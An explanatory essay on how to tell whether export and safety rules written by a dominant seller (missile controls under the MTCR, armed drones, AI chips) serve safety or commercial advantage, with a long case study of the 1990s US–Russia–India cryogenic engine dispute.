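# Export and safety rules written by the leading seller: missiles, drones and AI

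## How to tell a safety rule from a sales strategy

Governments restrict who may buy missiles, armed drones and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they are dangerous, but also want to sell them because they are valuable. The United States has at some point been the largest or most advanced exporter of each, and it has also proposed rules for selling them. In 1987 it joined other missile suppliers in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to restrain missile exports. In 2016 it proposed principles for exporting armed drones, and since 2022 it has restricted foreign purchases of the most powerful AI chips and asked allies to do the same. China, which also sells drones and AI, has proposed rules too, as have the companies that build the leading AI models.

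The leading seller, whether a state or a company, usually knows the product's dangers better than anyone else because its own engineers have watched it fail. It also has the most to gain from a rule that slightly favours it. In AI, technical expertise in the most advanced systems "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" while the US government tries to catch up, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who recognise how little they know tend to ask the dominant firms for advice. Those firms often recommend standards that match their own internal practice, which competitors with fewer resources or a different design will struggle to meet. A foreign government is in a weaker position still because it may depend on the seller for both the product and the facts about it, so it can neither dismiss the seller's advice nor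 accept it without question.

Others may respond to a leading seller's proposed rule in three ways, and one often occurs without the others. They may believe the rule's stated purpose (trust), follow the rule (adoption), or accuse the seller of using safety or security as cover for winning customers or holding back rivals (the capture charge).

Adoption is the easiest of the three to observe, but also the easiest to misread. Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Only the last comes close to trust. A government might follow a chip rule because it fears losing American technology, while privately thinking the rule is a swindle. Hurd concedes that nobody can observe an actor's reasons directly, but different reasons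 do leave different traces. If governments obey out of fear, one should expect heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching.

### The export licence

Most of the rules at issue work through export control, a body of law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. That permission is an export licence, which covers a specific transaction. About 95 percent of exported items need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. For the rest, the U.S. Department of Commerce tells exporters to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses civilian goods with military uses.

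The item's technical characteristics can be measured, but the other four facts concern the customer, and the licensing officer has to judge them. This judgement allows a licence to target safety risks precisely, because the same machine may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. It also lets a government approve a sale to a friend, refuse the identical sale to someone else, or delay an application until the buyer concedes something unrelated. A buyer who sees only the refusal cannot easily tell whether the reason was safety, favouritism or bargaining.

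### How a proposal becomes normal practice

A country's export licences bind only its own exporters. To restrain other sellers, the leading seller has to persuade them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of such persuasion. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life cycle into three stages.

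In the first stage, norm entrepreneurs, who are people or organisations with strong ideas about proper conduct, try to persuade a critical mass of states. The model example is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who campaigned for the neutrality of army medics after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. The second stage begins at a tipping point, which rarely arrives before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, and which many norms never reach. The norm then "cascades", meaning that states adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or care how others regard them. In the final stage, the norm becomes routine and people stop arguing about it. The campaign for women's suffrage persuaded twenty states between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

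Which states adopt a norm matters as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call some states "critical" because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. When the campaign against land mines reached its tipping point in 1997, support from France and Britain mattered more than support from a country that neither made nor used mines. For an export rule, the critical states are those able to export. A club of suppliers can therefore work with far fewer than a third of the world's states, as the MTCR does with 35 members, but it can fail if one capable seller stays out.

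The leading seller is an odd fit for the first stage, though. Finnemore and Sikkink explain most norm entrepreneurs by empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, and the suffragists and Dunant had nothing to sell. A state that proposes limits on a product it dominates may hold the same convictions, but its audience can also explain the proposal by commercial interest. Finnemore and Sikkink do describe much norm-building as strategic, and they observe that many entrepreneurs act on a redefined view of their interests rather than against them. They also note that norms prompt justifications. The United States kept explaining why it needed land mines in Korea, and in doing so conceded that a norm existed. When a seller breaks its own rule but justifies the exception, the rule still has some force.

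### How a safety rule can earn money

An idea from economics shows why the charge of regulatory capture is so often plausible. Salop and Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can gain by making its competitors' production more expensive. This is cheaper and surer than predatory pricing, the older worry in competition law, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. The rivals need not leave the market, since a rival with higher costs cuts output at once and the dominant firm can then raise its price or take the lost share. Government can impose these costs through a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

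Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy pays when the rule pushes up the market price by more than it pushes up the dominant firm's own average cost, or

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s))

where ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), σ the dominant firm's market share, ε the responsiveness of demand to price, and s the responsiveness of the rivals' supply. The right-hand side is the price rise that follows if the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged.

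As an invented example, suppose that the dominant firm has half the market, that ε and s both equal 1, and that a new safety standard costs rivals $6 a unit. The price rises by $2, so the dominant firm profits from the standard if complying costs it less than $2 a unit, even though the standard does burden it. If the firm has nine-tenths of the market, the price rises by only about 55 cents, because there is little rival output left to suppress. A near-monopolist's commercial motive is instead to keep newcomers out, which Salop and Scheffman note higher costs can also do.

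An export ban that a country imposes only on its own firms sends customers to their competitors, which gives the country a commercial motive to ask other sellers to accept the same ban. But a sincere seller would ask too, because one seller's ban doesn't reduce the danger if customers can buy the same product elsewhere, so the request is weak evidence of motive. The terms are better evidence, especially whether the thresholds are just low enough to ban what rivals make and just high enough to allow what the country that wrote them most wants to sell.

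Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, supplied the other idea in the same year. While reviewing proposed federal regulations from 1976 onwards, he had met industry representatives who were afraid that the economists would abolish costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains their fear using the example of American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell illegal drink and prefer a day without legal competition. Each group gets what it wants, and regulators are content because the law is simple to administer.

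Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that a rule's details show who the bootleggers are. Bootleggers want limits on selling alcohol but would be ruined by limits on drinking it. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, devices that clean exhaust gas, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. This delighted producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups, but miners of cleaner western coal lost the advantage that a simple limit on pollution would have given them. Yandle's warning signs are rules that prescribe a particular technology when requiring a result would be enough, and exemptions for existing producers. He also cast the European Union as a bootlegger for resisting a carbon permit trading scheme that would have cut American costs under the Kyoto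 climate agreement.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is a weak test for bad faith because nearly every rule enriches somebody. Yandle half admits this when he remarks that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". When federal protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of public forest to loggers, the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, reported quarterly earnings up 81 percent. That profit is no evidence that the owls could have done without the trees. Likewise, proof that a missile or chip control helped its author's industry shows that a commercial interest was involved, but not whether the safety argument was right.

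### Governments and the companies that sell

So far "the seller" has stood for both a government and its firms, but the two can want opposite things. When a government restricts chip exports, the chipmaker loses revenue. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stressed that private firms lead much AI innovation and that their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are based.

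The division makes sincerity harder to judge. A company that protests loudly against its own government's rule probably did not write it, which counts against the simplest version of the capture charge. But other firms in the same country may gain. A ban on chip exports hurts chipmakers, but it also slows the foreign competitors of companies that use chips to build AI models. The government also loses less than the headline figure for lost sales, because most of that money would have gone to companies. It loses some tax revenue and faces political trouble from angry firms and irritated allies. A company that refuses a sale under its own rule loses the revenue directly.

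Foreign observers may not distinguish a firm from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that achieved superhuman play at the board game Go. DeepMind is based in Britain but belongs to the American firm Alphabet, and the researchers consistently treated its abilities as an extension of American state power. Such an audience trusts a firm's promise only as much as it trusts the government behind it, and doubts a government's restraint if its firms keep selling.

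### Five tests

Since motives are out of sight, an outsider has to work from conduct. Five questions do most of the work.

1. Does the rule cost its author sales?
2. Does it bind the author as well as others?
3. Does it survive when its cost rises?
4. Are its criteria public, and does the author apply them equally?
5. Do outsiders have a say in the rule, or a means of checking it?

The question about cost rests on the theory of costly signals, acts that an insincere actor would be unlikely to take. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models when such acts can build trust between states. In the model, reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A large sacrifice therefore reassures only if an insincere actor would be unwilling to make it, and a ban on sales that the seller could never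 have made fails this test. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a set of laboratory experiments on Kydd's model, found strong support for the direction of the predicted effects, though laboratory volunteers have far less at stake than governments.

A rule that exempts its author may still reduce danger, but it will be hard to get others to trust it, because critics can point to every exemption as a contradiction. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asked why states with overwhelming power often fail to get their way, and looked for the answer in social as well as material limits on power. Farrell (2013), in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, applied a related argument, developed with Finnemore, to the leaks of secret American documents by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. The leaks did their damage less by revealing new facts than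 by proving what others had only suspected, that Washington's deeds clashed with its rhetoric. An arms exporter is in a similar position when it sells to a customer that its own principles appear to rule out.

Endurance matters because some rules require little sacrifice from their author at first. A seller without competitors loses little by refusing a customer, who has nowhere else to go and may come back. Once a rival offers a substitute, the seller who refuses loses the sale and perhaps the customer. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, describe a severe form of this problem, in which an aggressive state might keep its word for years while waiting until it was powerful enough to break it.

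The questions about equal treatment and outside checks both came up in a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over petrol. In 1990 the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to make petrol cleaner. The agency's rule measured most domestic refiners against the quality of their own 1990 petrol, but held most importers to a fixed national average. Venezuela and Brazil, whose refiners had to meet the fixed standard, complained to the WTO. In 1996 its Appellate Body ruled that the measure qualified as conservation, but that the way the United States had applied it was "unjustifiable discrimination" and a "disguised restriction on international trade". The United States had not seriously explored cooperating with the two governments to verify foreign refiners' data, and it had considered the cost of the fixed standard for its own refiners but not for foreign ones.

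The judges asked whether the United States had treated foreigners as it treated its own firms, and whether it had tried to work with them. They did not need to find that American officials were lying about clean air. They placed the burden of proof on the party claiming the exception, and they declined to make the rule's legality depend on its eventual effects, which might take years to show. The case concerned imports, so it sets no precedent for export controls, but the same method can be applied to them well enough.

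None of the five questions is decisive. A government may keep its criteria secret because publishing them would help smugglers. It may drop a costly rule because rivals ignored the rule and buyers could get the product anyway. A government that sincerely wrote a rule for safety can therefore fail a test, so it makes sense to treat each answer as evidence and weigh it by its strength.

### How much a single act should change a buyer's mind

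Bayes' rule makes that idea precise. To update the odds that the seller is sincere, we multiply them by the probability that a sincere seller would act as this one did, divided by the probability that an insincere seller would. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a seller is sincere, and the seller then adopts a rule that reduces its sales. If a sincere seller would do this with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.1, the odds that the seller is sincere rise from 1:1 to 6:1, and the buyer's belief rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. Later a competitor appears and the seller drops the rule. If a sincere seller would do this with probability 0.2 and an insincere one with probability 0.9, the odds fall to 6 × 0.2/0.9, or about 1.33:1, and the belief falls to about 0.57.

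| What the seller does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Buyer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Adopts a rule that costs sales | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Then drops it under competition | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Or keeps it under competition | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Instead proposes a rule both kinds would propose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The last row shows why so many announcements of principle fail to persuade foreign governments. If a sincere and an insincere seller would both make the announcement, it gives no information about which one is making it, however well drafted it is. After the retreat, the buyer's belief that the seller is sincere is 0.57, still above its starting point, because on these numbers few insincere sellers would have adopted the costly rule. If the rule had cost the seller little from the start, the retreat would have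 lowered that belief well below 0.5.

Starting beliefs matter just as much. A buyer who began at 0.1, perhaps after earlier disappointments, would rise only to 0.4 after seeing the costly rule and fall back to 0.13 when the seller dropped it. So an ally and a rival can both reason correctly from the same conduct and still disagree about whether to trust it.

The arithmetic holds only if the seller remains the same kind of seller. The seller may change, because governments change and people in government change their minds, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Suppose the buyer who is now 0.86 confident of the seller's sincerity sees a one-in-four chance that an election will bring in a new government, whose sincerity the buyer would again put at 0.5. The buyer's confidence that whoever holds office after the election is sincere is then 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.77, even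 though the seller has done nothing wrong. The discount grows the longer the buyer needs the commitment to last. Someone ordering a single shipment can ignore it, but a country building its air force or its computing industry around a foreign supplier has to allow for several elections.

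## 1987–2016: Missile exporters write common rules and India objects

The missile rules of 1987 provide the longest record for applying these tests. Seven industrial states negotiated them in private. In 1992 the head of India's space agency called them "blatantly discriminatory", but in 2016 India adopted them and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime.

### How seven governments agreed

American officials began to worry in the late 1970s, when several governments they suspected of wanting nuclear weapons were also building rockets. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and India launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen 1997), a history of the Missile Technology Control Regime's first decade, describes how these countries bought parts and know-how from a few industrial states, often as civilian goods. In November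 1982 President Ronald Reagan ordered his officials to work out controls with other suppliers. They began with Britain and soon brought in France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan.

The seven left out the Soviet Union, which was selling Scud missiles to Arab governments. The official explanation was that allies could reach agreement more easily. Bowen thinks it more likely that Washington expected Moscow to refuse, because missile exports earned the Soviets money and influence.

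Space rockets were the hardest issue in the talks because a rocket that can lift a satellite can also lift a warhead. The Americans needed about eighteen months to persuade all six partners to control space-launch technology as well as missiles. The partners risked losing civilian business and goodwill in the developing world. The seven governments reached a consensus in 1985 and announced the regime on 16 April 1987, though France, Italy and West Germany issued no statement about their own part in it.

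The agreement changed little for the United States, because the restrictions were "virtually identical" to those it already imposed on its own exporters, as Ozga (1994) notes in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*. Its competitors now faced the same restrictions, which fits the commercial motive in Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs. But American exporters had faced them alone until then, which is hard to explain as a sales strategy.

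### What the members promised

The regime has a short set of guidelines for how governments should judge exports and a long technical annex that sorts the goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets, cruise missiles and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and large engines, and the factories that make them. Washington later stopped treating many drones as missiles. Category II covers less sensitive goods, such as propellants, structural materials and navigation instruments, most of which also have civilian uses.

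Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" to any Category I export, whatever its purpose. They make exceptions only rarely, when the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. They do not export factories for Category I items at all. Each government judges Category II exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that the goods will help to deliver weapons of mass destruction. In 1993 the members extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they believe the buyer intends for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

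Each government applies the common rules through its own law, and the decision to export remains its "sole and sovereign judgement". The regime has no treaty, no inspectors and no penalties. Members rely on regular meetings and on a policy of refusing any sale that another member has refused, which *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls "no undercut". In the regime's first 29 months, by Ozga's count, the United States denied 29 licences and the other members reported 13 denials.

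John McCain, then a US senator, called the regime "nearly toothless". In November 1990 Congress passed a law that the administration of George H. W. Bush had opposed. It requires the president to punish firms and governments for trade that the regime forbids. The president may not impose these sanctions if another member has authorised the export, so members that interpret the rules loosely usually escape punishment, and the law falls mainly on countries that never accepted the rules.

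If the Category I rule was written to serve its makers' interests, the payload and range thresholds are a likely place for that to show. Richard Speier, a Pentagon official who worked on the negotiations, described how the thresholds were chosen in a first-hand account, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), which the CSIS paper quotes at length. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group based the payload threshold on an estimate by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state could soon build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. It based the range threshold on a map of Korea, the most compact theatre in which such missiles seemed likely to appear. These are military reasons, but Speier helped write the rule and had good reason to present them favourably.

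The limit also happened to suit the United States. According to CSIS, the Soviet Scud was the only complete ballistic missile above it that had spread widely. The guidelines also exempt piloted aircraft, which can carry the same warheads further and which the United States sold in large numbers. At the regime's launch, a Reagan official defended the exemption on the grounds that missiles strike faster and with more surprise, and that nobody could impose comparable controls on an aircraft trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year. The second reason amounts to an admission that the aircraft market was too valuable, or at least too established, to restrict. In 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister called the exemption "clearly a double standard". The exemption does not make missiles any safer, but it meant that the rules burdened Moscow and Beijing more than Washington.

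### Why a short-range missile can still be Category I

A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller can quote a short range by advertising it with a heavy one. To close this loophole, the members judge a missile by how far it could fly carrying 500 kg.

Simple physics shows how much the trade matters. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle travels a distance

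R = v² ÷ g

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The speed comes from the rocket equation,

v = u × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the missile's mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the propellant has gone. A lighter warhead takes the same amount off both masses, which increases their ratio and so the speed. The range grows with the square of the speed.

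Suppose a missile has 2,500 kg of propellant and 700 kg of structure, and its maker advertises that it carries 800 kg for 290 km. Its mass falls from 4,000 kg to 1,500 kg during the burn, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.98. With a 500 kg warhead, its mass falls from 3,700 kg to 1,200 kg, and the logarithm is 1.13. The missile is then about 15 percent faster when its engine burns out and flies about 32 percent further, or some 380 km, which puts it well inside Category I. A weaker missile of the same build that carries 800 kg for 180 km would fly only about 240 km with 500 kg and would stay outside Category I.

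China and the United States had this argument over the M-11, a Chinese missile. China said the missile carried 800 kg for 290 km and so fell below the limit. The United States replied that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km. In 1994 China accepted the American principle of inherent capability, under which a missile's advertised combination of range and payload does not matter.

### China's promises and the growth of the club

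China came to follow the rules without joining as it negotiated the end of American sanctions. In 1991 its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, argued that states should not be bound by agreements they had taken no part in. That summer the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese firms for selling M-11 parts and technology to Pakistan. In February 1992 Qian promised in writing that China would observe the guidelines if the United States lifted its sanctions on satellite and supercomputer technology. China threatened to withdraw the promise that September, after the United States agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and again a year later, when the United States imposed new sanctions over Pakistan. The United States also ended sanctions in return for China's 1994 concession on the M-11.

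Bowen cites a CIA report that in late 1996 China was still giving the missile programmes of Iran and Pakistan "a tremendous variety of assistance". Hurd's account of obedience from fear predicts this record, since China complied when sanctions were at stake but complied poorly where the enforcer could not easily see. China remains outside the regime, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) still lists it as a state that agreed in 1992 to adhere to it.

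The membership grew from seven to 25 by the end of 1993 and 29 by 1997. The new members gave Ozga's sources various reasons for joining. Ireland and New Zealand feared that traffickers would route goods through them. Finland wanted secure access to Western technology. South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, wanted to be "part of the club". Israel did not join, but agreed in 1991 to follow the guidelines after the United States threatened it with sanctions. Few of these states seem to have doubted that missiles were dangerous, but self-interest or fear explains the timing of most decisions better than a change of conviction.

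From 1993 the United States made joining the regime more attractive. Under President Bill Clinton, a country that gave up its offensive long-range missiles and enforced export controls could join, keep its civilian rockets and buy parts for them from other members. Brazil joined on these terms in 1995 and kept a satellite launcher whose parts the members had spent years trying to block. Russia joined the same year and, by special exception, also kept its long-range missiles, while American officials told Ukraine to give up even its Scuds. Some American critics said the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket".

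The rules have spread less far among states outside the regime. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined 49 non-member states and found that more than half had private space companies working on missile technology, but only a little over a third had written a version of the regime's control list into national law (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

### Did the rules slow anyone down?

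Bowen concludes that the regime slowed the spread of missiles "dramatically" by making them more expensive and politically harder to develop. The study is a policy history that follows each programme through government statements, press reports and congressional papers. This is a good way to find out why a particular government changed course, but it cannot show what would have happened without the regime. The countries that gave up missiles were often changing in other ways at the same time.

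Supporters of the rules most often cite Argentina's Condor II as a success. Argentina presented it as a satellite launcher, but it had a projected range of 800 to 1,000 km, and American intelligence found in 1988 that the plan was to supply 200 missiles each to Egypt and Iraq. Firms from several member states were helping to build it, some after their governments had signed up to the rules. Washington blocked sales of American technology to one of these firms, Italy's SNIA-BPD, and allowed them again only after Italy had addressed its concerns. Italian prosecutors charged nine former employees, but the case collapsed in 1992 because the alleged exports predated Italy's 1990 law on arms exports.

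Argentina's defence minister announced the cancellation in May 1991, and the country became a member two years later. Bowen attributes the decision largely to the members' embargo and to American diplomatic pressure. Two other possible causes are that Iraq, by then under a United Nations embargo, could not have taken delivery, and that Argentina's government wanted better relations with Washington for reasons that went far beyond missiles.

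The other cases leave a similar mixture of causes.

| Country | What happened to its rockets | Evidence that the rules mattered | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Launcher delayed, military missiles abandoned | In 1988 the air force blamed the rules for a delay until at least 1992 | Poor prospects of earning back the cost |
| South Africa | Launcher cancelled in 1993 | The government wanted to join the regime | The government judged that the launcher could not compete commercially |
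| India | Programme delayed but not stopped | France and Russia withheld technology | Early access to Western know-how let it continue |
| North Korea | Development and exports continued | None | Already isolated, and dependent on the income |

Brazil's case is the best evidence that the rules caused delay, because its government complained about the delay at the time, though foreign obstruction may have been a convenient excuse. The rules had limited effect on North Korea, which had little trade left for the members to threaten. In December 1996 a panel led by the former CIA director Robert Gates criticised American intelligence for placing "too much of a burden" on the regime as a barrier to hostile states. Overall, the rules seem to have delayed countries that needed Western parts and wanted Western goodwill.

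### The charge that suppliers had formed a cartel

Among the reasons Ozga records for governments staying outside the regime are that it let developed countries protect their space industries, kept poor countries militarily weak and left trade among its own members free. Even the CSIS paper, which admires the regime's early record, calls it a "small cartel of like-minded nations".

The MTCR does resemble a cartel, because both have to stop their members from undercutting one another. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, MTCR members tell one another which sales they have refused so that none gains a commercial advantage. The MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime*, a pamphlet for governments and companies, advertises "a level playing field". But an ordinary cartel restricts supply to raise prices, whereas these suppliers mostly declined to sell Category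 I goods to outsiders at any price. If they profited, they did so in a neighbouring market, such as aircraft or satellite launches. India made the second accusation, and the evidence about it is unusually rich.

### The engine contract

In the 1980s the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch its own two-tonne communications satellites into an orbit 36,000 km up. The cheapest design needed a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. ISRO estimated that developing one would take about fifteen years from scratch and six with imported technology, according to the Indian magazine Frontline.

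Japan refused to share its engine, and talks over an American one failed. France asked for Rs 1,000 crore (ten billion rupees) and apparently wanted limits on commercial launches. ISRO was inclined to accept, but the finance ministry refused. In the 1970s, ISRO had declined a French company's offer of the same technology for Rs 1 crore (ten million rupees). The space historian Brian Harvey, quoted in Sanskriti Magazine, gives a slightly different account. He says the American firm General Dynamics and Europe's Arianespace both offered engines at prohibitive prices before the Soviet Union made a lower bid.

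In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two complete stages and the technology to make them, with an option on three more stages, for Rs 235 crore. Published dollar values range from $120 million to $350 million. The rupee figure is the safest because the contract was in rupees. It was worth about $128 million at the exchange rate of the time. The Soviet price was less than a quarter of the French one in rupees.

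Both sides had some warning. In 1989 the United States had threatened France with economic sanctions for offering cryogenic technology to India, and in June 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to observe the regime's guidelines. One ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, told colleagues that the deal would bring sanctions and that a weakened Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure, but nobody would listen. The Week's opinion article *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) retells the episode and blames ISRO for failing to read the rules before it signed.

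By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had inherited the contract. Washington demanded that Russia cancel it. On 11 May 1992 the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced a two-year ban on American exports to Glavkosmos and ISRO, imports from them and government contracts with them. It said that all the regime's members considered the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, and that cancellation might lead to a waiver. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee adopted then-Senator Joe Biden's amendment to block aid to Russia if the sale went ahead, according to *How US sabotaged Indai's space programme* (2023), an article in the partisan Indian weekly Organiser. Kempton and Du Preez's case study *Up in Arms* notes that Pakistan and China also lobbied President Boris Yeltsin against the sale.

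Russia gave way in July 1993. It invoked the contract's force majeure clause, telling India that unforeseen circumstances prevented it from handing over the technology. It could still sell finished engines. In September Russia signed agreements with the United States that included a $400 million contract for work on the International Space Station and permission to launch nine commercial satellites into high orbit by 2000, at prices no more than 7.5 percent below those of Western firms.

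India and Russia then rewrote their contract. India would receive four flight-ready stages and two mock-ups, and could buy three more stages for $3 million each, but would get no technology. Frontline reports that the Indian government did not want ISRO to cancel the contract, because Russia was India's main arms supplier. Russia also asked for payment in dollars, and the rupee cost nearly doubled.

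### Missiles or markets?

The United States first answered India by citing the text of the rules, which supported the American position. Category I includes engines with a total impulse, or thrust multiplied by burning time, of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Russian stage carried about 12,000 kg of propellant, and engines that burn hydrogen and oxygen expel exhaust at roughly 4,500 metres a second. The stage's total impulse was therefore about 54 million newton-seconds, some fifty times the threshold. Russian and Indian officials nevertheless insisted that the deal complied.

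U. R. Rao, ISRO's chairman, had a better argument, that the engines were poorly suited to missiles. Liquid hydrogen boils away unless it stays extremely cold, so an army cannot keep a missile that uses it fuelled and ready. Rao said that no country used such engines in missiles, and India already made the solid propellants that suit them. According to Frontline's summary of a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the Americans answered that the danger lay in the know-how that would come with the engines, because learning to join rocket stages would help India build long-range missiles. The suspicion was plausible, since Bowen writes that both India and Brazil had moved technology from civilian rockets to military ones.

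India and Russia both proposed an international inspection to settle whether the deal complied. The United States sent its own team to Russia but did not respond to the proposal. Its failure to respond is the weakest part of the American case and resembles the petrol dispute, in which the WTO faulted Washington for neglecting joint verification.

The guidelines contain an assurance that seems to favour India: they are "not designed to impede national space programs", on condition that such programmes "could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. The regime's website describes the technology in a satellite launcher as virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile, and on that view almost no launcher meets the condition. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) confirms that the controls contain no general exception for space programmes.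 Wilson and Swope's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (2025) reports that the United States generally did not use the assurance at all, and discouraged launchers begun after 1987 even in member countries that had no nuclear weapons. India was therefore not singled out, but it had good reason to think the assurance empty.

India accused Washington of wanting to keep a cheap competitor out of the satellite-launching business. By 1993 the Indian press was writing that the United States was "afraid of competition", in the words of *Countdown to self reliance*. Several documents partly support the accusation. A 1972 presidential directive, which Ozga lists as the start of American policy, banned the export of launcher technology because of both the missile threat and growing competition in the launch industry. The United States offered other nations launches at cost instead. Clinton's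 policy of September 1993 discouraged new launchers on grounds of "economic viability" as well as nonproliferation. Yuri Koptev, who had led the Russian negotiators, was the most explicit. He told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that cancelling the transfer would remove a potential competitor to Russia and the United States, as India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993) reported. He estimated that American goodwill was worth about $600 million to Russia and the Indian contract only $350 million.

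Koptev's remark shows why Russia gave in, but it is poor evidence of the American motive, since he was trying to persuade angry legislators to accept an unpopular concession. General Dynamics' reported offer is more awkward for Washington, because if an American firm was free to sell India a similar engine, the objection to the Soviet one looks like commercial rivalry. But the offer doesn't show that the company had an export licence, and Harvey's account doesn't indicate that it included the technology to build more engines, which was what American officials objected to.

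The settlement is the best evidence that the United States was worried about India gaining know-how rather than about India competing for launches. The United States let Russia supply enough engines for seven flights, which it would have wanted to stop if it had been bent on keeping India out of the launch business. It also gave Russia, a far stronger competitor than India, its first regular entry to the commercial launch market. The price floor and the limit on the number of Russian launches show that American officials were protecting their own launch firms in the same talks, though they seem to have been protecting them mainly from Russia.

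On the evidence, the capture charge plausibly describes American interests but mostly fails to explain American conduct. It was still persuasive in India, where officials could see a rule they had not helped write, a rejected inspection and a rival industry that had gained, but had no access to Washington's deliberations.

### India builds its own engine

In 1994 ISRO began developing its own cryogenic engine. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported that a minister had told parliament it would be ready for testing by the end of 1998 and would cost 3.35 billion rupees ($108 million). The engine first flew successfully in January 2014. In the meantime India used six of the seven Russian stages. Two of those flights succeeded, two failed because of the Russian stage, and two failed because of Indian booster motors.

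If the original contract had gone to plan, India might have mastered the technology by about 1997, so the dispute may have delayed it by as much as seventeen years. India caused some of that delay itself, because ISRO had twice put its own cryogenic work aside. The ban also did not stop every transfer. Indian scientists claimed in 1993 that they had already received the engine's drawings, and Bowen cites reports that Russia completed 60 to 80 percent of the transfers, some after it had promised to stop. The rule delayed a space engine by many years but did not end India's missile programme. India tested a shorter-range missile, the Prithvi, in February 1997, and a month later its prime minister denied that the government had cancelled the longer-range Agni.

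### An open code, and India's entry

France had suggested a different kind of rule in May 1991, when it called for a "code of good conduct", notification of space launches and agreed terms for civilian cooperation in space. The idea became the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which 93 states launched in November 2002. Any state may subscribe, whether or not it makes missiles. Subscribers promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. They also agree to notify one another before launches and to outline their missile and space-launch policies in an annual declaration. The Code is not legally binding, and it does not ban any missiles or control exports.

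The Hague Code of Conduct answers the complaint that a few sellers had written the rules in private, and it puts the same modest duties on the United States as on everyone else. In exchange, it gives up most of the MTCR's force, since a subscriber can keep building missiles as long as it announces the tests. Openness makes the code easier to trust, but China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, the states whose restraint would count most, have still stayed out.

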